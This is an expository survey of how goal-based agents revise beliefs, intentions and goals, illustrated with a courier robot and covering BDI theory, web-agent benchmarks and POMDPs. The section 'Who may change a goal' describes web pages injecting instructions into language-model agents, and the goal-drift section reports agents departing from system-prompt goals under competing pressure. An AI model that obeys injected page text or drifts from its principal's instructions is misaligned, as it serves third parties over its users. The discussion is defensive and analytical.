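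This result depends on the courier knowing that the door will stay locked. If the courier thinks the caretaker might open the door in time, some acceptable future remains and the parcel stays an active goal, however unlikely that future is.

In the doctoral thesis *Rational Agents*, Khan (2018) calls this an "optimizing" agent and contrasts it with a "committed" one. A committed agent keeps its present intentions even when it gets the chance to pursue a more important goal that conflicts with them. A committed courier, for example, would still deliver the letter.

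Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, replace the priority list with values and costs. Their agent is rational if it meets five conditions:

- its beliefs are consistent;
- it believes it can carry out each intended action;
- its intended results are consistent with each other;
- it does not already believe that it has achieved any of them;
- no other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a greater benefit.

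When the agent learns something, it revises its beliefs by the AGM rules, does not change its desires, values or costs, and looks for the best set of intentions. If several sets are equally good, it chooses the one that shares the most intentions with its old set, and if there is still a tie, the smallest. Grant and colleagues call this *parsimony*. The crate has a benefit of 6 and the letter has a benefit of 4, so their courier also switches to the crate. If both had a benefit of 6, the courier would keep the letter because of parsimony.

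Assigning values to goals allows trade-offs that a strict priority list does not. Suppose the courier had two letters, each worth 4. In Grant and colleagues' approach, it would deliver both letters for a total of 8 and leave the crate behind. Khan and Lespérance's optimizing courier would still deliver the crate, because no number of lower-priority goals can outweigh a higher-priority one.

An agent may also need to revise its intentions after good news. Grant and colleagues describe a traveller in Paris who plans to take a taxi to the airport early enough to eat well there before flying to London. A friend in London then promises dinner at a fine restaurant, so the traveller can take the cheaper bus. Getting takeaway on the way and eating at home are now equally good plans. Parsimony gives no reason to prefer either, because each has only the flight in common with the old plan.

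Finding the best set of intentions can take a lot of computation. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a better set exists is NP-complete, even if revising the beliefs takes only one step, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, Leask criticises Grant and colleagues' model for leaving out time. Each intention is a single unit that always succeeds if the agent can start it, and carrying out one intention never affects whether another is possible. The courier cannot unlock room A until it has the key, so in this model it cannot hold separate intentions to fetch the key and then unlock the room. It also cannot replace only part of a plan. Grant and colleagues had acknowledged some of these limits, saying they left out time and interactions between actions to keep the model simple.

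Leask also criticises the agent programming language that grew out of Khan and Lespérance's work for ranking goals but not the plans for achieving them. A new plan must not make the agent's existing goals impossible, but the agent does not check whether it can complete all its goals.

### Coherence between beliefs and intentions

Van Zee and colleagues make time central to their model. They build on a proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a planner stores its beliefs in one database and its intentions in another, and the two must remain consistent. Van Zee and Doder report in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) that Shoham also developed the idea into a calendar application called Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

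An intention in this theory is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. *Strong beliefs* do not depend on what the agent intends, for example "room A is locked". *Weak beliefs* depend on the assumption that the agent will carry out its intentions, for example "the recipient will have the parcel by noon". The agent can use weak beliefs to plan further, and it gives them up when it drops the intentions they depend on.

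The *coherence condition* connects the two databases by requiring that the agent's strong beliefs leave it possible to carry out all its intended actions in their planned order. An earlier version by Icard and colleagues checked the precondition of each action separately. In Van Zee and Doder's example, a researcher can afford either a workshop or a conference, but not both, and would still pass the earlier check while intending to attend both. The courier's battery poses the same problem, because it has enough charge for the parcel or the crate but not both.

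The agent does not have to believe that the preconditions hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they will fail. It can plan a delivery for noon without yet knowing how it will get a key.

New information may arrive together with a new intention. The agent first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM rules, ignoring its intentions. It then revises its intentions according to five postulates:

- **P1.** The result is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
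- **P2.** The agent adopts the new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even if it has to drop all the others.
- **P3.** If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all and adds it.
- **P4.** The agent adds nothing else.
- **P5.** It drops no more than necessary, so putting back any dropped intention would make the set incoherent.

When the courier learns about the lock, it drops the parcel and keeps the letter. P4 prevents it from taking up the crate without a proposal from the planner. If the planner then proposes the crate, P2 makes the courier accept it and drop the letter. The newest intention takes priority here, whereas the oldest request does in the theory of Shapiro and colleagues. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the planner has already decided it wants the new intention.

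In this theory, a new intention can never change a strong belief, which protects the agent from wishful thinking. By contrast, Grant and colleagues include a procedure in which an outside party tells the agent to adopt an intention, and the agent changes its beliefs to make the intention rational. For example, a sender could tell the courier to deliver to room A, and the courier would conclude that it must be able to get in. This makes sense if the sender has already arranged for someone to open the door, but if the courier can't get in, the order has given it a false belief.

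Van Zee and colleagues prove a representation theorem for their postulates. A revision rule satisfies them exactly when it comes from a plausibility ordering of worlds and a selection function that chooses which intentions to keep. Van Zee and Doder point out that Grant and colleagues offer postulates without such a theorem. The theorem adds less for intentions than for beliefs, because the five conditions on the selection function match postulates P1 to P5 one by one and mostly restate them.

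Coherence is a weak requirement because it is met if there is at least one possible way to carry out the intentions. Van Zee and colleagues imagine a household robot that intends to buy food and cleaning equipment but has money for only one of them. Its intentions are coherent if it could get the rest of the money by robbing a bank. If there is no other way to get it, the robot will weakly believe that it is going to rob the bank. Similarly, a courier that can force doors could keep its intention to deliver to room A after learning about the lock. The designer can give the robot a strong belief that it will never do such a thing, but the robot might later revise that belief. If an agent should never take an action, van Zee and colleagues recommend removing that action from its options.

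The result can also depend on whether news arrives all at once. In another of their examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and it forms a new intention to see a film at the time of the meal. If it considers both changes together, it keeps the dentist and adds the film. If it learns about the conflict first, it may keep the meal and cancel the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, so the agent has cancelled the dentist unnecessarily.

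### Is minimal change right for goals?

Shapiro and colleagues ask whether goal revision differs from belief revision in any essential way. One difference is the reason for keeping changes small. An agent that drops beliefs without evidence against them loses information about the world that it may need. This argument does not apply to goals, since keeping a goal does not make the agent better informed.

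Grant and colleagues instead give practical reasons for small changes, which take less effort and make the agent easier for others to predict. These reasons matter if someone in room D is waiting for the letter, but the designer can include them as a penalty for switching. If breaking the promise to deliver the letter carries a penalty of 3, switching to the crate is worth only 3, less than the letter's 4. The courier then keeps its goal of delivering the letter without a special rule about minimal change.

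It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. Parsimony counts intentions, so it depends on how the programmer divides up the work. Suppose the courier can keep either the letter or an equally valuable job of switching off the lights on two floors. The two options rank equally under parsimony if the programmer wrote the lights job as one intention, but the lights job ranks higher if it was written as two. Postulate 6 rules out this kind of dependence on wording for beliefs.

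The most serious difficulty is that some goals only serve other goals. Suppose the courier planned to fetch a lift key to reach room A. After it abandons the delivery, it can still fetch the key, so P5 makes it keep that intention even though the key is now useless. The model of Grant and colleagues avoids this because an errand with a cost and no value makes the whole set of intentions worse. Pollock and Gillies raised a similar objection about beliefs. To revise its intentions sensibly, an agent needs a record of what each one is for.

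These measures also don't account for progress. Leask's alternative compares complete sequences of future actions, starting from what the agent has already done. In one example, a cafeteria robot has just picked up a cup when one of its two customers cancels. The robot keeps the cup for the other customer's drink.

### When the obstacle disappears

Suppose the caretaker now tells the courier, which has not left yet, that room A was open all along. The table shows which jobs the courier pursues before and after this correction.

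| Account | After learning that room A is locked | After learning that this was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues | parcel and letter | not covered |
| Shapiro and Brewka | crate | parcel and letter |
| Grant and colleagues | crate | parcel and letter |
| Khan and Lespérance, optimizing agent | crate | not covered |
| Khan, committed agent | letter | not covered |
| Van Zee and colleagues | letter | letter, until the planner proposes the parcel again |

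Three of the accounts do not cover the correction because they deal with knowledge, which by definition cannot turn out to be false. Khan and Lespérance's optimizing agent can reactivate a goal that was inactive only because it conflicted with a more important one. The crate goal becomes active this way when the parcel goal turns out to be impossible. But a goal the agent knows to be impossible never returns. Khan and Lespérance expect much of their theory to extend to beliefs.

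Shapiro and Brewka argue that an agent should reconsider an abandoned goal if it was wrong to think the goal impossible. This seems right for the courier, since the sender still wants the parcel delivered and the only reason for giving up was false. Under Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, the courier's belief about the recipient likewise returned once the caretaker corrected the mistake. Van Zee and colleagues use those postulates for repeated revision of beliefs, but their intention database stores only the agent's current intentions, so the planner has to keep a record of the abandoned delivery.

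The case for returning is just as strong if the caretaker really had locked the room and unlocks it at noon, because the reason for the goal still holds. If the sender had cancelled the order, the courier would have no reason to deliver the parcel, even with the door open. An agent therefore needs to store the requests it has received separately from the goals it is pursuing, and delete a request only when the requester cancels it, someone fulfils it, or it expires. Even if the request is still stored, the sender may have made other arrangements after hearing that room A was locked, so the courier should check before it sets off.

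An agent that reconsiders its goals too readily may never finish anything. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate this with Bobby, a household robot sent out to buy beer. On the way, someone orders it to clean the house, so it turns back. Just as it is about to start mopping, someone asks it to clear snow off a car. A courier that always recalculates the best set could similarly alternate between the crate and the parcel as reports about the door change. A courier firmly committed to the crate would avoid this, but it would leave the more valuable parcel behind even if the door to room A were open.

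## How running agents adopt, suspend and drop goals

A courier that finds room A locked needs a way to suspend the delivery. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) gives each goal a state and specifies what can change that state.

### The life cycle of a goal

Harland and colleagues write a goal to achieve something as achieve(κ, S, F). The context κ must be true before the agent may start, S is the condition for success, and F is the condition for failure. The courier's goal might be

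achieve(building open, recipient has parcel, building closed ∧ recipient does not have parcel)

A maintenance goal also has a condition C that the agent should keep true. Each goal is in one of five states. A *pending* goal is one the agent has yet to decide about, and an *active* goal is one it is pursuing. A *monitoring* goal is a maintenance goal whose condition currently needs no attention. A *suspended* goal is on hold, and an *aborting* goal is one the agent will drop once it has finished cleaning up.

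| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| new → pending | the agent decides to consider a goal, such as a request or a step in a plan |
| pending → active (achieve) or monitoring (maintain) | κ is true and the agent decides to start |
| monitoring → active | C is false, or the agent predicts that it will become false |
| active → monitoring | the agent has restored or protected C |
| pending, monitoring or active → suspended | the agent decides to pause |
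| suspended → pending, monitoring or active | the agent decides to resume, usually because a condition it set for itself has come true |
| active or suspended → aborting → gone | the agent decides to abort, then finishes cleaning up |
| any state except aborting → gone | S or F is true, or the agent decides to drop the goal |

An agent drops a goal whether it has succeeded or failed, and there is no separate "achieved" state. The courier therefore has to record a completed delivery among its beliefs.

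Dropping a goal immediately ends it and any plans for it, while aborting a goal runs a clean-up procedure first. If the sender cancels while the parcel is in the courier's tray, dropping the goal leaves the courier in the corridor with a parcel it has no reason to carry, whereas aborting the goal lets it return the parcel first. Once a goal is being aborted, it can't be revived, so if the sender decides during the return trip that they want the parcel delivered after all, the courier needs a new goal.

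The prediction in the third row improves on maintenance goals that only repair failures after they happen. The Mars rover in Harland and colleagues' example should keep its battery at 10% or more. If the charge falls below that, the rover adopts the goal of reaching 30%. If it predicts the drop, it charges to 60% beforehand. Prediction also helps with conditions that an agent cannot restore once broken, such as never handing a confidential parcel to a stranger, if the agent foresees the danger.

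Harland and colleagues have the agent drop an achievement goal when it can find no plan for it. They considered suspending the goal instead, since a plan might turn up later, but worried that suspended goals would accumulate. Suspension seems better for the courier at the locked door. The courier can set "room A is unlocked" as the condition for reconsidering the goal, which takes little computation to check and keeps the request from being lost.

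All changes to a goal's state take priority over plans. In each cycle the agent updates its beliefs, moves its goals between states, finds plans for active goals that lack one, and only then acts. If a cancellation arrives while the courier is halfway down a corridor, it therefore takes effect before the courier's next step.

Other systems divide the cycle differently. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which an agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into one or more plans, commits to one of them and dispatches it. Each goal may need exclusive use of certain resources, so if two robots select goals that need the same machine, the second has to reject its goal and choose another.

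### Goal-driven autonomy

Harland and colleagues deliberately leave out how an agent decides to suspend or drop a goal. One answer is *goal-driven autonomy*, in which the agent treats a surprise as a reason to reconsider its goals. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) set out the procedure in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*. The example below applies it to the courier on its way to room A.

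1. *Expect an outcome.* A planner takes a model of the environment, the present state and the current goal. It returns a list of actions and, for each action, constraints that the next state should satisfy. After "enter room A", the courier should be in room A.
2. *Detect a discrepancy.* The courier compares what it observes with those constraints and finds that it is still in the corridor.
3. *Explain it.* It looks for a cause and concludes that the door is locked.
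4. *Form a new goal.* Given the explanation and the present state, it forms the goal that the caretaker has opened the door.
5. *Choose among goals.* It adds this goal to its pending ones, changes or deletes others if necessary, and picks the one to pass to the planner next.

The explanation matters because different causes call for different goals. A jammed wheel would also leave the courier in the corridor, but in that case the courier should call a technician. An agent that only replanned would keep looking for a way into room A in both cases.

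In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) built an agent called ARTUE on this procedure and tested it in a US Navy training simulator. In the first of three scenarios, the agent had to identify nearby ships and, after a submarine attacked without warning, also find and destroy the submarine. In the second, it was carrying cargo when a storm arose, and it had to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it had to hunt a submarine that was laying mines and sweep the mines. Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that removing any component, including the one that managed goals, made it perform worse.

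ARTUE formed its goals using rules that experts had written by hand, each with a fixed level of importance, so it could not respond to situations the experts had not foreseen. Powell and colleagues replaced the rules with examples that the agent collected by asking an expert what to do. They trained the new version on the storm and submarine-hunting scenarios, with 30 trials per scenario and ten repetitions, using a program in place of the expert. The new version held 90% of the performance ARTUE had achieved with its handwritten rules after five trials of the submarine hunt and after fifteen of the storm. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the first scenario and 11.2 in the second.

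Those scores depended on the expert also criticising the agent's mistakes after each trial. Less frequent criticism mostly slowed the learning, but without any criticism the agent sometimes failed catastrophically. It could form a wrong assumption early on and never ask a question that exposed the error.

Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, let a human trainer override the system's choice of goal in a simulated city after an earthquake. The trainer points out which feature of the situation made the choice wrong, and the system adds an exception to its rule. For example, the default rule "do nothing" gets the exception "unless someone is buried, in which case dig them out". The trainer had to add one rule when the system moved from a small test map to a map of Kobe, and none for Montreal, where the system created 1,380 goals. Brameld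 and colleagues checked that the system assigned and executed goals successfully but did not compare its rescue results with another system's.

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, doubt that an agent needs a separate component to manage its goals. They argue that ARTUE's decline without its goal manager is weak evidence, since an engine also stops without its carburettor, yet fuel injection might still be better. They propose instead a planner with one fixed aim, to minimise total cost. In their test, a navy ship protected four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. Each move cost 1, each hit on a cargo ship 20, and each cargo ship lost 80. Before each move, the planner sampled 30 situations consistent with its beliefs, looked five steps ahead in each, and chose the action with the lowest average cost.

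Across 200 random worlds, this planner had a lower average cost than ships that patrolled a fixed route or moved to defend a cargo ship after an attack. Only a version that could see the submarines did better. The ship also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

McKenney and Ruml conclude that the planner works as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they never ran ARTUE in their grid. Their experiment does show that an agent can appear to switch goals while its only real goal stays fixed. The designer's work shifts to setting the penalty for losing a cargo ship, here 80, and including submarines among the situations the planner can consider.

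### Goals that a user revises

In these experiments the world surprises the agent. A user can also change the request while the agent is working on it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, a benchmark from October 2026, test how well web agents handle this. A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Each task has the form

T = (I₀, {(M₁, I₁), …, (Mₙ, Iₙ)})

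where I₀ is the initial instruction, each later Iₖ is a revision, and Mₖ is the *milestone* that triggers it. A milestone is a stage that any successful attempt at the current goal must pass through, such as having searched for daytime flights and seen the results. Once the agent reaches Mₖ, it receives Iₖ before its next step.

The milestones are meant to make the comparison between agents fair by interrupting each one at the same stage of the work. Interrupting every agent at the same percentage of its run would be simpler, but agents take different routes. Zhang and colleagues measured when each agent reached the first milestone, as a percentage of the length of a run without revisions. In the median task, the earliest and latest agents were 36.4 percentage points apart, so a fixed percentage would have interrupted them at quite different stages.

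Each instruction consists of constraints, and a revision changes which of them are in force. Where g is the set of constraints in force, the three kinds of revision are as follows.

| Revision | New set of constraints | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | g ∪ {c} | "Get a signature as well." |
| Unconditional override | g with c replaced by c′ | "Leave it at the front desk instead." |
| Conditional override | g with c replaced by c′ if condition q holds, otherwise g | "If the office is closed, the front desk will do." |

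The first two make clear what the user now wants. With a conditional override, the agent has to find out whether q is true before it knows which constraint applies. In terms of the postulates for goal revision, the user has already decided what to give up, and the agent only has to make the change.

Zhang and colleagues built 181 such tasks from two existing sets of web tasks, averaging about seven constraints each. They gave five models up to 100 steps per task. The table shows the average share of constraints satisfied, the share of tasks in which the agent satisfied all of them, and how often the agent's next few actions fitted a revision it had just received.

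| Model | Constraints satisfied | Full success | Fitting response | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 42.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.698 | 43.1% | 66.8% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5% | 68.3% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.604 | 39.2% | 68.4% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2% | 68.8% | 24.9 |

The agents usually met most of the user's requirements but failed at least one in more than half the tasks. Responding promptly to a revision helped only modestly. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, satisfaction of a revision's constraints was 0.720 when the immediate response fitted the revision and 0.696 when it did not. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest gap, 0.587 against 0.465. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable but chose the more expensive one.

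DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's small lead in full success warrants some caution, because the same model helped build the tasks, judged when agents had reached a milestone, and graded the results.

Much of the difficulty behind the low success rates seems to lie in the tasks themselves, not in revision, at least when the user only adds requirements. Zhang and colleagues ran the five models on 30 tasks of this kind, giving them the requirements in stages and, for comparison, all at the start. Staged delivery improved the score in 32% of cases, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-Flash tended to do better with the staged version and Claude Opus 5.5 worse. The comparison did not include overrides, where an agent has to stop following an earlier instruction.

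How the agent takes in a revision matters. Zhang and colleagues tried six procedures for this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks. *Rewriting* merges all the instructions so far into one. *Clearing* deletes the record of the agent's interactions, and *resetting* also returns the browser to its starting point.

| On receiving a revision | Constraints satisfied | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
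| Carry on as before | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Rewrite | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Clear | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| Clear and rewrite | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| Reset | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| Reset and rewrite | 0.525 | 61.5 |

Rewriting probably helps because the agent no longer has to work out from a series of messages which constraints still apply. Resetting discards searches and filters that would still have been useful, and some agents used up their steps repeating them. In terms of the goal life cycle, editing an active goal and keeping the progress made works better than aborting it and adopting a new one. Only one model was tested, so the sizes of these effects may differ for other models.

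### Revision and drift

Suppose the courier was originally ordered to hand a parcel to the recipient but takes it to the front desk. The sender may have overridden the order, in which case the courier is right. Or the order may be unchanged, and the courier may be repeating what it did with its last fifty parcels. The second case is *goal drift*, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from an instruction that nobody has changed. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs a record of the instructions in force as well as the courier's route.

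In the loop, a revision applies the goal-revision rule ρ and produces a new g, while drift leaves g unchanged and appears in the policy π. A conventional BDI program has few ways to drift. Harland and colleagues store each goal with an identifier, a type and a set of rules, all fixed while the agent runs, so only the goal's state and plan can change. By contrast, a language-model agent may keep the user's exact words in memory throughout a run and still give them less and less weight as other text accumulates.

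To measure drift, experimenters have to keep the instruction fixed and put the agent under pressure to depart from it. They also need a control run without the pressure, because an agent that fails may be unable to do the task. DynaRev was not designed to measure drift, since its instructions change and a missed constraint can have many causes.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) is an early controlled measurement of how agents drift from their goals. The researchers gave agents a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model tested drifted to some degree, though the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a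 growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Because that version of Claude dates from 2024, the study is more useful as a guide to detecting drift than as a measure of how much today's agents drift.

### Who may change a goal

A change in an agent's behaviour counts as a revision if whoever asked for it had the right to, and as an error if not. Every revision in DynaRev is genuine, so its agents never have to check who asked. Agents on the open web do have to check, because a language model reads web pages in the same way as its instructions. "Only consider nonstop flights" looks the same whether the user typed it or an airline put it on a page. Without a rule for which text counts as a revision, the agent can only guess from the wording and context, both of which can be chosen by whoever wrote the page.

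An agent needs information from web pages to apply conditional overrides, so a rule to ignore the pages wouldn't work. If the user accepts an overnight flight when daytime flights cost over $150 more, the agent has to read the prices to know which constraint applies. A workable rule would let the agent use the page to decide whether the condition is true, but not to add a condition or a constraint. An airline could still steer the agent by displaying a false price, but only between two options that the user had already accepted.

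BDI programs have part of this rule built in. In the interpreter that Bordini and colleagues describe, anything the agent perceives becomes a change in its beliefs. Goals enter separately, as initial goals, steps in a plan, or requests from other agents. A note on a door can therefore trigger only reactions that a programmer has written into the agent's plans. However, the interpreter treats another agent's request like one of the agent's own initial goals, so a programmer who wants the agent to accept requests only from certain senders has to add a check.

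The way agents drop goals in the design of Harland and colleagues is more exposed. When an agent decides to drop goal I, it adds the sentence drop(I) to its beliefs, and the goal then disappears. If outside messages could add to those beliefs unchecked, anyone could end any goal by sending that sentence. Ordinary operating systems would not catch the problem because, as Foster observes, they have no concept of authority tied to a goal. They can check whether the courier's software may open a door, but not whether opening it serves the sender's request.

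Authority can also be limited to certain changes. A designer could let the sender abort a delivery, the caretaker suspend it during a fire drill, and the recipient name a different room but not a different recipient. In Brameld and colleagues' system, the trainer has much broader power, because a correction changes the rule that produces goals and so affects every similar case afterwards. An agent that learns its goals from people therefore needs to be at least as careful about who teaches it as about who gives it orders.

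Even a careful list of permissions leaves some cases to judgement, because users can tell an agent to follow other people's instructions. For example, a sender may tell a courier to follow the signs at the front desk. If one sign reads "All parcels must be left here", the courier has to decide whether the sender meant that one too.

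## Translating between goal-based agents and POMDPs

An environment responds only to an agent's actions. If the courier turns left, the effect is the same whether it chose the turn using a stack of intentions or a table of probabilities. A designer can therefore run a BDI agent inside a POMDP and measure how well it does, even though the POMDP contains no intentions.

### A BDI agent as a policy with internal state

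Suppose fixed rules update the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Together with the agent's place in its current plan, these make up its internal state z. As in Wilson's policies with memory, one function updates z after each action and observation,

z′ = φ(z, a, o)

and another, π(z′), chooses the next action. For a BDI agent, φ runs belief revision, goal revision, filtering and plan selection in turn. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call z an "agent state" and let it contain anything the agent can update in this way. The rules may involve chance, but they can't depend on anything outside z, a and o. If a programmer edits the goals halfway through a run, the edit has to count as an observation.

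The agent may not know the state s of the environment, but the pair (s, z) follows a Markov process. Someone who knows the POMDP can therefore score the agent by solving

V(s, z) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) V(s′, φ(z, a, o)), with a = π(z),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and observations o.

For example, take two BDI couriers and assume that nobody cancels. Each adopts the intention to deliver to the room that its first reading names, and then takes another reading. If the new reading agrees, it delivers. If the reading disagrees, one courier drops its intention and starts again, while the other switches its intention to the other room and looks for confirmation of that. For the switching courier, let v₁ be the value when it intends the right room and v₂ the value when it intends the wrong one:

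v₁ = −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 v₂

v₂ = −1 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 v₁

This gives v₁ ≈ 7.14 and v₂ ≈ 0.71. Since the first reading is right 80% of the time, the courier's score from the start is −1 + 0.8 × 7.14 + 0.2 × 0.71, or about 4.86. The same method gives 5.29 for the courier that drops its intention.

Both numbers match earlier results because the dropping courier behaves exactly like the optimal controller, which counts the lead, and the switching courier behaves like the controller that remembers only its last two readings. The couriers perform differently only because of one line in their rules for intentions.

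Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by relying on z. The current z and the action must together determine the expected reward, and they must also determine the probabilities of the next z. When the dropping courier intends A, room A always leads by one reading and has probability 0.8. When the switching courier intends B, room B has probability 0.8 after a single reading of B but only 0.5 after A and then B, so z does not determine the expected reward of a delivery.

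An agent whose internal state fails these conditions can sometimes do better by acting at random or by letting its actions depend on the time. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent has two actions and never observes anything. The best rule that ignores the time picks the second action with probability about 0.39, and it does better than always picking the same action.

Wilson counts two such agents as the same if they have the same set of memory states and, in every deterministic POMDP and from every starting point, one step gives the same reward and leaves the memory and the environment in the same state. The agents can still differ in how they would update after actions they never choose. Once we relabel "intends A" as "A ahead by one", the dropping courier and the lead counter are the same agent.

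### Reading beliefs and intentions off a machine

The translation can also go in the other direction, from a machine's behaviour to the beliefs and goals it might have. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts with a machine that has internal states, inputs and outputs. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of some POMDP. The machine counts as solving that POMDP if its assigned beliefs change according to Bayes' rule and every output is an optimal action for the current belief. The POMDP need not match the machine's real surroundings, and the machine never receives the rewards.

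The lead counter passes both tests when nobody cancels and the model has a discount factor just below 1 and an extra state for a finished job. Its map takes "level" to a probability of 0.5, "A ahead by one" to 0.8 and "deliver to A" to 0.94. The courier that remembers two readings fails under the same model because the same memory can correspond to two different probabilities.

Passing the tests for some POMDP shows very little about a machine, however, because every machine solves a POMDP with one hidden state and a reward of zero for everything. Only one belief is possible in that POMDP, so it never changes, and every action is optimal. An interpretation is informative only if the POMDP rules out most of what the machine could have done. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so most practical agents have no interesting interpretation.

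*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention directly from a policy, for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent intends a set of states if, from every state, its policy reaches that set with the highest probability any policy could achieve. This is easy to check by computer, but it again counts foreseen side effects as intended. The dental patient who is certain of pain would intend it, because her policy reaches it with probability 1, which is the maximum. The definition also counts impossible outcomes as intended. A courier that cannot fly would intend to fly, because no policy gives it more than a zero chance of flying.

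### What "the goal changed" can mean

Someone who sees the courier turn round in the corridor might say that its goal has changed. That could describe three different events, each of which a POMDP represents differently.

The courier may have moved to *a new subtask*. For example, it might interrupt a delivery to recharge because it would otherwise run out of power on the way. A BDI program would record the delivery goal as suspended and the recharging goal as active, but the reward function has not changed. The policy has reached an internal state in which recharging is the better action.

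The sender, who is the courier's *principal* (the person it acts for), may also have *new wishes*. The designer can add a variable w to the state for what the principal currently wants, and write one reward function R((s, w), a) that covers every value of w. The courier then has to work out w, just as it has to work out the recipient's room.

Finally, there may be *a new standard of evaluation*. Suppose the building's owner has judged the courier by its speed, but from Monday judges it by how little it disturbs people. A busy corridor and the back stairs both lead to the same door. The old standard requires a higher reward for taking the corridor, and the new one requires a higher reward for taking the stairs. No single reward function over the original states can satisfy both, for the same reason that no Markov reward could make the courier alternate between lifts.

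The designer could add the standard in force to the state, which would make the third event look like the second. But the designer would then have to decide how many points of speed equal one point of quiet, which neither standard specifies. The courier would also come to care which standard applies. If nobody foresaw the change, the designer has no variable to add and is left with two separate decision problems, one before Monday and one after. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, see the single reward function as a limitation of POMDPs, because an agent cannot pursue one reward function for a while and then another.

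### A cancellation the courier may not hear about

In the courier's original POMDP, every reading showed the order's true status. If instead the sender cancels with probability 0.1 on each step, and a notice reaches the courier only half the time, the order's status becomes a hidden goal variable.

After one step, the order stands with probability 0.9. Silence is certain if the order stands and has probability 0.5 if the sender has cancelled it. After a silent step, the weights are therefore 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability that the order still stands is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

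The effect of further silence depends on whether the sender repeats the notice. In the table below, either a new notice arrives with probability 0.5 at each step after a cancellation, or the sender gives notice only once and it is lost with probability 0.5.

| Silent steps | Order stands, repeated notices | Order stands, single notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.843 |
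| 5 | 0.894 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.517 |

The probability never falls below 8/9 with repeated notices, because a cancelled order would probably have produced a notice by now, but it falls towards zero with a single notice. Modelling a single notice also requires a slightly more general model, since the observation depends on whether the sender cancelled during this step. Sinha and Mahajan's POMDP allows this by giving a joint probability for the next state and observation.

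Suppose the courier knows that the recipient is in room A. If the order stands with probability q, a delivery is worth 30q − 20, so the courier should deliver only when q is above 2/3. If notices are repeated, q always stays above 2/3, but with a single notice it drops below 2/3 at the seventh step without a notice.

A BDI courier that keeps its goal until it hears of a cancellation ignores this. On a ten-step walk with a single notice, it delivers a live order 35% of the time and a cancelled one 33% of the time. Otherwise, it hears the notice and returns the parcel. Its average score is about −3.0, so it would do better to return the parcel before setting out. The designer could add a rule to drop the delivery once q falls below 2/3, but that threshold comes from the rewards.

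Even with the badge reader, the best rule is still to wait for a lead of two if the courier starts with even odds on the rooms and hears repeated notices while it queries. The expected score under this rule is about 2.04, compared with 3.56 if every notice arrived at once. A reliable way to hear from the sender would therefore raise the expected score by about 1.5 per parcel.

### From policies to plans and back

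The internal-state construction turns a whole BDI agent into a policy. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) look for a closer match between the parts of the two models. They first assume that the agent can see the state, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The BDI agent and the MDP agent then have the same states, actions and transition probabilities. The BDI agent also has a deliberation component, which picks an intention, here a state the agent has committed to reaching. Its means-ends component then finds an *i-plan*, a fixed sequence of actions for reaching that state.

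An i-plan *obeys* a policy if the plan and the policy give the same action in every state the agent expects to pass through. A policy *conforms* to an i-plan if it picks the plan's actions in the states that result from carrying them out. Simari and Parsons state three propositions, each with the conclusion that every i-plan of the BDI agent obeys the optimal policy.

| Proposition | Environment | Assumptions about the BDI agent |
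|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible state, actions with certain outcomes | it picks the intention and the plan with the highest reward |
| 2 | visible state, actions with chance outcomes | it picks the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility |
| 3 | hidden state | as in 2, with beliefs in place of states |

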